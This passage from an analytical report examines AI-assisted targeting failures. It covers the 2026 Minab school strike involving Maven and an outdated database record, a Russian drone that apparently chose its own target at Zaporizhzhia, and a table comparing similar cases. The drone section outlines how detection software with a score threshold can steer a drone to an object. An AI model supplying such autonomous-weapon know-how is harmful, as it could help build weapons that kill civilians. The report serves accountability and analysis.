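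*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, another Bloomberg story, published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote remarks about them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official targeting database, and the remarks never reached commanders. The story also cites a New York Times report that an analyst had noticed years earlier that the building appeared to be a school and had told one other person. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

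That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it "unable to meet current needs". Its planned replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source. MIDB also supplies the no-strike lists of places that US forces must not attack, so a correct entry might have both removed the school from the list of targets and put it on a no-strike list.

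Records of places that nobody expects to attack are especially likely to be old. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains MIDB, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and the IRGC's navy had not been a priority.

Updating such records is slow. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American agencies began updating their records on several thousand targets there with new satellite images and other intelligence, which took more than a year. If they covered 3,000 targets in twelve months, they completed about eight a day, and at that rate 1,000 targets in Iran would have taken four months. But a thorough update covers much more than whether a building has a playground outside, and a recent photograph might be enough to show that.

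The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated for seven years, which would date them to about 2019. A commercial satellite image from 2018 already shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. If the officials' images were of similar quality, they showed evidence of a school and might have been enough to identify it.

### What Maven did in the campaign

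The DIA passed the building's military label to US Central Command, which ran the war. Officers there used the agency's data to create coordinates for the strike. They were supposed to check old data against newer images or information from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. According to The Intercept (2026), a proper check means comparing the target with other intelligence and assessing both the target and any civilian presence as close to real time as possible.

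By 2026 Maven, Palantir's software, had become central to this work. It combines more than 150 data inputs so that commanders and their staff can view and coordinate an operation in one place. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and help plan each attack, down to the munitions and fuel. Maven also uses Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents. According to The New York Times, Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

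In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, including assessing how each fit the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half. This average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because planners had prepared the targets beforehand and could work on many at once. But the number of targets indicates how much checking they had to finish in the final days of February, after the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault.

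The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. The IRGC's navy was a priority because it could disrupt shipping in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Public accounts do not make clear how much the software's ranking contributed to this recommendation, but a site labelled as an IRGC naval facility would probably have ranked high whether a person or a program did the sorting.

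Lavender had to infer from proxies whether a man was a militant, but at Minab people had already categorized the site. A more accurate classifier or a higher threshold would therefore not have removed the school from the list unless the software had also checked that label.

Specialists including imagery analysts, lawyers and operational commanders normally review a target after that. Albergotti writes that people would have reviewed the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they would usually have asked for computer vision to compare older and newer satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison. A reviewer who saw only the outdated information had little reason to, especially if the file looked consistent.

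### The attack and the death toll

The war began on a Saturday morning, during the Iranian school week. When the staff heard the news, they closed the school and began calling parents to collect their children. Many parents said the missiles came within about half an hour of the first notice. One teacher was in the yard with her preschool class at around 11.16 a.m. when the first missile struck. She said the second hit the building less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), which has compiled testimony from survivors and families.

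The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Two missiles hit the school. The mission found that the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first explosion. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had led a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety and that the second missile hit that area. Iran's Education Ministry reported three attacks on the school, but the evidence for two is stronger.

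Published death tolls range from about 156 to more than 175.

| Source of the count | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, updated October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |
| Minab County prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, earlier count | 168 | Most |
| Iranian officials, March 2026 | At least 175 | Most |

The lower figures are more reliable. Airwars identified all 157 people by name, using sources independent of the prosecutor's list. The prosecutor, an Iranian official with little reason to understate the deaths from an American attack, reduced an earlier official count of 168. Besides the pupils, the prosecutor listed 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The explosions damaged many bodies so badly that only DNA tests could identify them, which may explain why the first counts were too high.

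The UN mission appears to have accepted a similar total. NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports at least 178 deaths in two American strikes that day, including 22 in the city of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a higher figure of 168 children and 14 teachers, which may come from mistaking state media's total of 168 for the number of children.

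### What officials say about the Pentagon's inquiry

President Trump at first blamed Iran, saying that its munitions were inaccurate. But Just Security notes that munitions experts judged the photographed fragments consistent with a Tomahawk missile, and that the United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile. By 11 March, the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the error to outdated targeting data. A Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) separately reported that an error in the target list probably caused the strike.

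Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, then appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to conduct a fuller investigation. Its findings are known only from anonymous officials. Some with direct knowledge of the inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from small decisions that added up, several of which offered a chance to prevent it. They said they could disclose only part of the inquiry.

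According to these officials, some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. The staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on a target, though the officials did not know why. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and said that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract provides.

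The staff seem to have trusted the lack of an alert, which was an unusual form of automation bias. The lack of an alert could mean that the data were sound or that Maven had never tested them for the relevant problem. The Tornado's failure to answer the Patriot battery in 2003 was similarly ambiguous.

The inquiry also examined the lack of a review. After the Kabul strike of August 2021, the Biden administration had expanded the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians and that Hegseth also scaled it back sharply.

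No member of the civilian-harm staff reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not required. The staff would have mapped the civilian surroundings, assessed whether civilians were present and looked for less dangerous ways to attack.

The officials could not say whether the review would have raised doubts about the school, but the size of the team affected how much it could check. If a first check for nearby schools, clinics and homes took ten minutes per target, ten people could check 1,000 targets in about two working days, while one person would need about four weeks. At that rate, even if commanders had consulted the one remaining specialist, that person could have checked only a small part of the list before the attack.

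### Warnings about old intelligence

In July 2026, CNN reported that senior commanders had received warnings about the age of the intelligence and had gone ahead anyway. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) says three sources told the network that messages to senior officials described years-old intelligence that "needed to be re-vetted". According to The New Arab's summary of the report, the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. In a later CNN story carried by KEYT, two of the sources said the commanders had acted out of "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

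Some sources say staff relied on Maven for an alert that never came, which is hard to reconcile with other sources' account of commanders bypassing alerts. The two groups may have worked at different levels or with different software, and the platform CNN described may not have been Maven. Alternatively, the warnings may have concerned the Iranian data in general, so staff could have known that many records were old but still assumed that something would alert them if a particular building had changed.

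A general warning would have done little to identify the school. If most records carried the same alert, it would not have distinguished a disused barracks from a building full of children. But it would have given commanders a reason to postpone attacks on fixed sites until somebody had checked them. Unlike an incoming missile, a building can be attacked the next day. The planners wanted to strike before Iran could react, but waiting to attack one building on the edge of a base would probably have been only a small military disadvantage.

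American doctrine includes a procedure called target vetting, in which officials assess the accuracy of the intelligence and review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. Vetting is optional, but one former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it before the first day of a new campaign. Bloomberg reports that Central Command did vet targets before the war. Either officials vetted the Minab site and missed a school that had been operating openly for years, or a building with a very old record went onto the first day's target list without the check designed for such records.

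### The dispute over AI's role

Many critics blamed AI in the days after the strike, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the military had used AI in Iran. Former military officials and others who spoke to Albergotti instead blamed the analysts who compile target lists years before a war. They said the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, while the base at Minab was a fixed site that people had probably selected long before. Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

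The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that planners can trust a bad record even when no AI is involved. The CIA had supplied the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified it. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was overstretched.

The former officials' other claim, that AI might have prevented the strike, is less certain. Albergotti argues that software can process far more information than human analysts, and that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Computer vision could probably have detected the new wall and entrances, but military bases also build walls. A program that compared thousands of sites over ten years would flag many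 harmless changes, and someone would still have had to work out what each one meant.

A human analyst had already noticed the changes in 2019, but the information stayed in a tool that did not feed the targeting database. An AI that detected the same changes and stored its results in that tool would have made no difference. A program that searched both systems might have helped, as might an automatic comparison with public maps, which could identify the building as a school directly. Bloomberg reports that some targeting experts hope for such checks and that the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June 2026.

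Palantir has since added such a function to Maven. According to a person familiar with the work, it re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures on how many errors it misses or false alarms it raises. It will prevent a strike only if somebody acts on the alert, which commanders reportedly did not do in February.

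Other critics focus on speed and misplaced trust. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, sees a risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". Albergotti's article, published in March, includes this warning but still concludes that people, rather than AI, were to blame. Six months later, officials described the excessive reliance on Maven, and the article's headline now looks too simple. People created and neglected the false record, but Maven probably made it easier to attack so many places at such short notice. It is unclear whether slower preparation would have saved the school, since staff with more time could still have approved the target without questioning the label.

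### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

The UN mission, a panel of three independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, published its findings on 17 September 2026 as report A/HRC/63/61 (UN Human Rights Council, 2026). The investigators interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos, photographs and munitions. The United States did not answer their requests for information and meetings.

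The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or accidental damage from an attack on the base. This agrees with the old-label account, in which the missiles hit the place that officers had chosen. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

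What the commanders knew is more contested. A commander is negligent if he fails to notice a risk he should have noticed, and reckless if he is aware of a substantial risk and accepts it. The mission held that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

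CNN's account, if correct, supports this finding, because it describes commanders who knew that their data were old. Their defenders could reply that the commanders had no particular reason to doubt the record for this building. Suppose one in a hundred places on a list of 1,000 had passed into civilian use. Commanders who knew this would expect to hit ten civilian buildings without knowing which ones. They could hardly claim they were unaware of the danger, although lawyers might disagree about whether a 1% risk for each building was "substantial". The duty to verify is easier to apply, because checking recent images of the buildings would have been a small burden compared with the deaths it could prevent.

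The mission had no access to American records, so its conclusion about the commanders' state of mind rests on inference. According to The Straits Times, the mission wrote that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Pentagon officials quoted by Bloomberg and The New York Times instead trace the strike to the old label. Both accounts could be true if the commander was thought to be somewhere in the larger compound. But if planners chose the school building because of him, they had recent intelligence about the site, which makes it even harder to explain how they missed the children.

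Human Rights Watch (2026) had reached a similar legal conclusion in March, arguing that the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war even if nobody had meant to attack a school, because the military had not taken all feasible precautions. Admiral Cooper, by contrast, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The base next door may have been a lawful target, but that did not make the school a lawful target. If the missiles had been meant for the base, commanders would still have had to weigh the expected deaths at the school, which they could do only if they knew it was there.

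White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly responded to the mission's report by saying that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. She said Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes.

### The unreleased Pentagon report

The investigating general submitted findings to Central Command in April 2026. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon maintained that the incident was still under investigation.

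In November, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of which linked the deaths in Minab to the cuts in civilian-harm staff. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to a committee, a move Massie said would kill them, according to Prothom Alo's *US House blocks bid to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth*. CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* noted at the time that the United States had not directly accepted responsibility for the strike. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since.

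Information about the strike has also been restricted within the military. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, summarising another CNN report, says that as of early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a strike of this importance. An official told CNN that the review had to wait for the independent investigation. Another source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. Central Command had meanwhile given only a few officers access to the investigators' witness interviews, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used them.

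## The self-targeting drone at Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 2026

On 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent a drone to a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and, according to Ukrainian investigators, let its software choose a target there. The drone struck the wall of a neighbouring building, and the explosion killed three civilians. If the investigators are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, because nobody selected the object or approved the attack on it after launch. The missiles that hit the school in Minab, by contrast, flew to coordinates that people had entered. The main account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is a New York Times investigation of 24 August, which relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of Russian drones.

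### The attack

The drone was a Molniya ("Lightning"), a cheap fixed-wing aircraft made of plywood and simple parts. One version costs up to $1,600, according to Militarnyi's *Lightning 13*. The operator of a standard Molniya watches video from its nose camera through goggles and steers it into the target by radio. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reports that on 3 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia. He added that a drone detector "no longer saves you". Such detectors pick up radio signals, and this version has no radio link to its operator.

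Three days later, Russian forces attacked petrol stations in the city from the morning onwards, according to the Ukrainian news story *РФ від ранку атакує АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). The fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026). The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita writes that the drone descended steeply towards the station but hit the wall next door. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, tried to run as it came towards her and died after reaching hospital. The explosion also killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

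Шподарева (2026) reported in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* that the official count that evening was two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The dead were a young woman and a 41-year-old man, so Karpii was probably one of the three injured men on the list and died later.

### What people chose and what they left to the software

The operators chose the weapon, the time and the petrol station. According to the investigators, the software's task was to pick an object at the station, most likely the propane tanks.

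The operators' choice of a petrol station created most of the danger. It was the reason drivers and passengers were there, and an explosion at the pumps would have threatened them as much as one at the tanks. Rzeczpospolita reports that, according to local officials, the drones tested around Zaporizhzhia have targeted petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. A station can become a military objective if it supplies an army, but someone has to establish that before the launch, because a camera cannot show whose vehicles usually fill up there.

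Operators can also give the software a much wider choice of targets. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov describes showing a drone what a warehouse looks like, then telling it to fly in a certain direction and attack the first one it finds. At one petrol station, the software can choose only among objects a short distance apart, but a person who launches a drone with Beskrestnov's instruction may not know which building it will hit, or even on which street.

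### How software can find a tank and ignore the people beside it

Beskrestnov said the new Molniyas usually run YOLOv5, a freely available neural network for detecting objects in images, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). Like Maven's models, it draws a box around each object it detects and gives the object a category and a score. To attack a detected object, the drone also needs steering software. A simple method is to take the box with the highest score above the threshold, measure how far its centre is from the centre of the picture, and turn the drone to reduce that distance. The software repeats this with each new frame until impact.

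None of these steps requires information about people. If developers train a network only on fuel equipment, it treats a woman standing next to a fuel tank as background. Her presence does not lower the tank's score unless she blocks the camera's view of it.

The standard published version of YOLOv5 recognises 80 everyday categories, including "person", so the developers could have programmed the drone to turn away if it detected someone within, say, 30 metres of the target. Nobody has reported such a rule in the Molniya's code. The rule would usually prevent the drone from attacking a working petrol station in the daytime, but it would not protect anyone sitting in a car or standing behind a wall.

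The deaths seem to have resulted from a navigation failure rather than a misidentified target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. Detecting a propane tank in an image does not establish that the path to it is clear, so even a correct detection could have led the drone into the building. It may not yet have selected a target. The drone did not reach the propane tanks, so the idea that it was targeting them is an inference from what investigators say the software could recognise.

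### What the wreckage establishes

Times reporters saw two unexploded Russian drones and photographed the small computer inside each. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed that the computers were its Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars and can process video on board a robot or drone. According to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, Nvidia said it sells the modules to students, developers and startups and cannot track them after sale. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but resellers do.

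The computer is only one part of the evidence, and each part on its own has another possible explanation.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | Nobody steered the drone by radio | It could have followed a preset route or had an operator at the end of a cable |
| No radio signals from the group on 6 July | The same, for the drones in this attack | The same |
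| Jetson Orin computer | The drone could analyse video on board | The computer might have handled only navigation |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by camera | A drone on a preset route could use them too |
| Code with categories of targets | The software could select an object | Whether the fatal drone ran this code and used it |

The drone may have been controlled through a cable. Beskrestnov says that Russia is already testing a Molniya that trails a glass fibre back to its operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Such a drone would also emit no radio signal, though investigators would probably notice the spool. Ukrainian military intelligence announced on 12 August that it had found a Jetson Orin computer in a new Russian cruise missile, so the module's presence does not establish that a weapon selects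 its own targets.

The strongest evidence is the drone's code, which Ukrainian experts said they could read because the computer's storage was not encrypted. They said the developers had trained the software to recognise and attack certain kinds of objects, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the software as a tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. But this account of the software comes from one side in the war, and the Times' photographs and Nvidia's reply confirm only the hardware.

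It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza writes that the experts examined the remains of the fatal drone and others, and that the readable computer was in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia". The Insider says the computers were found in the wreckage of other drones, while Gizmodo says officials recovered one from the debris of this attack. The Times' article does not show the fatal drone's wreckage. Intact examples are hard to obtain, partly because the new Molniya has a separate circuit that sets off an explosion when someone opens its top cover.

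Two drones that look the same may run different software. Beskrestnov had earlier described a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no antenna, but this hardware was not enough for him to call it fully autonomous. He said that its navigation, search for targets and attack might become fully autonomous in the near future. On 7 July he said that the drones could already find and attack a target. He may have learned more in between, or Russia may have updated the software.

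The investigators' conclusion is still probably right. The group flew without radio signals in a city where similar drones had come down, and those drones reportedly contained software for selecting targets. This is much better evidence than anyone has published about the Kargu-2 in Libya. It remains uncertain whether this drone had the same software and whether the software had selected a target before the drone hit the wall.

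Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst who has argued for treating some software as an autonomous weapon, told the Times that if the findings about 6 July are confirmed, it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting AI killing civilians. The Insider's summary omits that condition. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted "without a human in the loop", a broader claim because it would also cover soldiers. Bondar called the Nvidia module the "best evidence" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, which could be true even if the account of this attack is wrong. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

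### Terminal guidance

Most of the drones in this war that news reports call AI-guided use terminal guidance, in which a person picks the object and software only steers the drone to it, as in the Kargu-2's manual mode. The drone can then hit the object even if jamming cuts the radio link. Trench Art, a military newsletter, dates the large-scale use of this technique to 2025 on Ukraine's short-range drones and to 2026 on its longer-range ones. Kohanets reported in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that Russia had also fitted some Molniyas with automatic lock-on and guidance before the autonomous version appeared.

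The word "autonomous" is often used for weapons whose targets are chosen by a person. *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* describes a Ukrainian system that automates 95% of the work of destroying a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone. An operator still selects the Shahed and orders the strike, so the interceptor is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

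With terminal guidance, someone has at least looked at the target and its surroundings shortly before impact. An operator might have noticed Bubynets, or the wall. But having an operator protects civilians only if the operator wants to avoid harming them. In November 2024, before the autonomous version existed, a Molniya wounded four civilians in a residential district of Kharkiv.

### The V2U

Russia had tried similar technology on another drone, the V2U. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but had enough computing power to detect objects and select targets. The drones had also flown in areas with heavy jamming and coordinated in groups using visual markings. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed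 Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in the V2U too, and concluded that the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground.

Beskrestnov told NV that the Molniya's system looks very similar to the V2U's, which Russia had been testing for several years. He also said that Russia used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. The Insider writes that nobody had reported deaths from Russian tests of this kind before July. This is weak evidence that nobody had died, because a drone that explodes may leave too little to distinguish it from a piloted one, and officials would then attribute any deaths to an ordinary drone attack.

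Beskrestnov worries about the Molniya because of the number Russia can build. He said Ukraine shoots down 30,000 a month, which is hard to reconcile with Euromaidan Press's estimate of up to ten launches a day around Zaporizhzhia. Even a few hundred a month would be far too many for investigators to take apart and examine one by one.

### Ukraine's tests

Ukraine has also tested such weapons, and one account of a test describes deaths. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told the magazine *New Scientist* that ten small drones had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier in what he called "Terminator" mode. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (Brizard, 2026) quotes him as saying that the drones had no connection to an operator and that "everything it sees will be killed". Operators later flew other drones over the area and found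 that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck.

Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for this, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will. Drones without a link also leave few operator logs or videos that could confirm it. His numbers suggest that the drones were not very effective. Even if a different drone hit each soldier and the truck, that would account for about three of the ten. The others may have struck the same targets, missed or found nothing.

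If the drones really attacked everything they detected, the choice of area was the only safeguard for civilians, and surrendering or wounded soldiers had no safeguard at all. Nasu described the same danger to such soldiers in discussing the Kargu-2.

More recently, Ukraine has tested drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the Times that they had attacked fuel depots and military equipment and that no civilians had died. Russia had reason to publicise civilian deaths, so the lack of any such report slightly supports his claim. But a drone without a communications link cannot send back pictures of what it hits, so Fedorov's claim is only as reliable as any observations Ukraine had from another drone, a satellite or a person near the site.

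The tests are also hard to reconcile with Ukraine's rules. According to Brizard, the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage, though the country has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. The ministry may apply the rules to weapons in regular service and treat experiments separately. Beskrestnov says that Ukraine began using AI to search for targets before Russia did and has its own prototypes. He says Ukrainian specialists have concentrated on finding hidden objects in reconnaissance footage, while Russia put the technology on its cheapest drone.

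### Camouflage and later attacks

People in Zaporizhzhia have started to hide objects from the software. According to Rzeczpospolita, they set up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks, so that the shape no longer resembles the tanks the network learned to recognise. The sheets would hardly fool a human operator who knows where the tank is, but the software might miss it if they lower its score below the threshold.

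This may protect the tank but not the people around it. A drone that fails to find its target is still flying with its explosives, and the next object that scores above the threshold could be a water tank beside a house. It is not publicly known what the Molniya does when it finds no match.

Camouflage can also endanger civilians. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, by a writer who has spent time with drone units, reports that soldiers wear civilian clothes to avoid drones, while autonomous targeting systems struggle to tell fighters from civilians. As more soldiers do this, an enemy has less reason to train its software to spare people in civilian clothes.

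Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, expects the Russians to look for the system's mistakes and correct them. Because the Molniya transmits nothing, they would have to find these by filming the attacks from other drones or studying footage that Ukrainians post. Jamming cannot stop the drone, so Ukraine has to shoot it down. Euromaidan Press reported the first confirmed interception of the autonomous version, over Zaporizhzhia, on 9 July.

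On the same day, another Russian drone hit a petrol station in the city and started a fire, killing one person and injuring three, according to UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026). Given the target and the date, it could plausibly have been an autonomous Molniya, but Russia was also attacking the area with human-piloted drones, and no public evidence establishes which kind this was.

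## What the cases share and why human review did not stop the errors

The table below compares the cases. In the Shawal Valley and Kabul, people drew the mistaken conclusions themselves, so those two rows show what can go wrong without a classifier.

| Case | What the machine decided | Data used | What the data lacked | Who checked | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Iraq, 2003 | An aircraft was an anti-radiation missile | Radar track, no IFF reply | Why there was no reply | Patriot crew, in about a minute | 2 killed | Strong: official inquiry |
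| F/A-18, Iraq, 2003 | A missile was coming; then it fired | False radar track | Any real missile | Nobody knowingly approved the launch | 1 killed | Moderate: mainly one expert |
| SKYNET, Pakistan, 2012 | How closely phones matched couriers' | Phone metadata | Why people travelled | NSA analysts | No known strike | Strong on the test, none on strikes |
| Shawal Valley, Pakistan, 2015 | Nothing known | Drone video, other surveillance | Who was out of sight | CIA analysts, over hundreds of hours | 2 hostages killed | Strong on the deaths |
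| Barisha, Syria, 2019 | An object was a vehicle | Drone video | Who was inside and why | Commander and aircrew, within minutes | 2 killed, 1 maimed | Strong on the attack, weak on Maven's part |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Possibly whom to attack | Camera images | Whether soldiers were surrendering | Unknown | No confirmed deaths | Weak |
| Kabul, 2021 | Nothing known | Drone video, a tip about a car | What the containers held | Drone crews, for eight hours | 10 killed | Strong |
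| Lavender, Gaza, from 2023 | How closely people matched known militants | Surveillance records | Who now held a phone | An officer, in about 20 seconds | Unknown number | Moderate: several witnesses, army disputes them |
| Building and home targeting, Gaza, from 2023 | Which buildings to hit, who was home, how many others | Phone locations, old population figures | Who was really inside | Officers, to varying degrees | At least 42 killed in one house | Moderate to strong |
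| USS Gettysburg, Red Sea, 2024 | Jets were "unknown" | Radar, faulty IFF and Link 16 | The jets' identity | Ship's crew and captain | 1 jet lost | Strong but redacted |
| Minab, Iran, 2026 | How to rank a site that people had labelled | Record about ten years old | That the building was a school | Several reviewers | At least 157 killed | Strong on the old record, moderate on Maven |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 2026 | Probably which object to hit | Onboard camera | People and a wall nearby | Nobody after launch | 3 killed | Moderate: one side's experts |

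Journalists and investigators examined most of these cases because something had gone wrong, so the table can't be used to estimate how often such systems err. In most of the cases, people had a chance to stop the attack. The F/A-18 case is the clearest exception, and Zaporizhzhia is probably another.

### What caused the errors

The most common cause of these errors is using an observable feature as a proxy for what a person or object is. A steep descent was taken as a sign of a missile, travelling like a courier as a sign of being one, and loading containers as a sign of preparing a bomb. Engineers could have tightened the Patriot's criteria, because missiles and jets differ in ways that radar can measure, but membership of an armed group may not show up in video or phone records. Signature strikes, SKYNET and Lavender all have this problem, and so would a Kargu-2 that selected people by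 their outline.

Only SKYNET and Lavender were clearly affected by having too few or badly labelled training examples. SKYNET had only seven couriers to learn from, and Lavender's developers reportedly labelled civil defence workers as militants. This may be because outsiders know so little about how the other systems were trained.

Old records misled people at Minab and in Gaza. How long a record stays accurate depends on what it describes. A note that a building is a barracks may stay accurate for ten years, a link between a man and a phone for a few months, and a report that he is at home for an hour or two. A single time limit would therefore not suit all targeting data.

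Maven's models, Lavender and the Patriot were all affected by conditions unlike those they were built for. Maven's models had to work in snow and Lavender after mass displacement, while the Patriot's automatic mode came from a weapon meant for much emptier airspace. Such conditions can also keep a system from detecting targets. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

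Several cases fit none of these groups cleanly. The F/A-18 was lost through interference and a misunderstood order, and the Gettysburg's crew had faulty equipment. At Barisha the software's label was correct, and at Zaporizhzhia the drone seems to have failed to fly around a wall.

People or programs also caused errors across the groups by treating the lack of a signal as information. The Tornado's missing reply, the unseen hostages in the Shawal Valley, the silent phones in Gaza and the alert that never came at Minab each had another possible explanation that nobody had ruled out.

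### Why approval can add so little

The most obvious limit on human review was time. A Patriot crew had about a minute, and Lavender's users said they spent about 20 seconds on a name. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that the claim of decisions within seconds was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. But accepting a certain level of confidence is compatible with quick checks. A commander who accepts one wrong name in ten may also decide that 20 seconds is long enough to check each name, which is roughly what the officers described.

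More time helps only if the reviewer learns something new from it, which the crews over Kabul did not do in eight hours.

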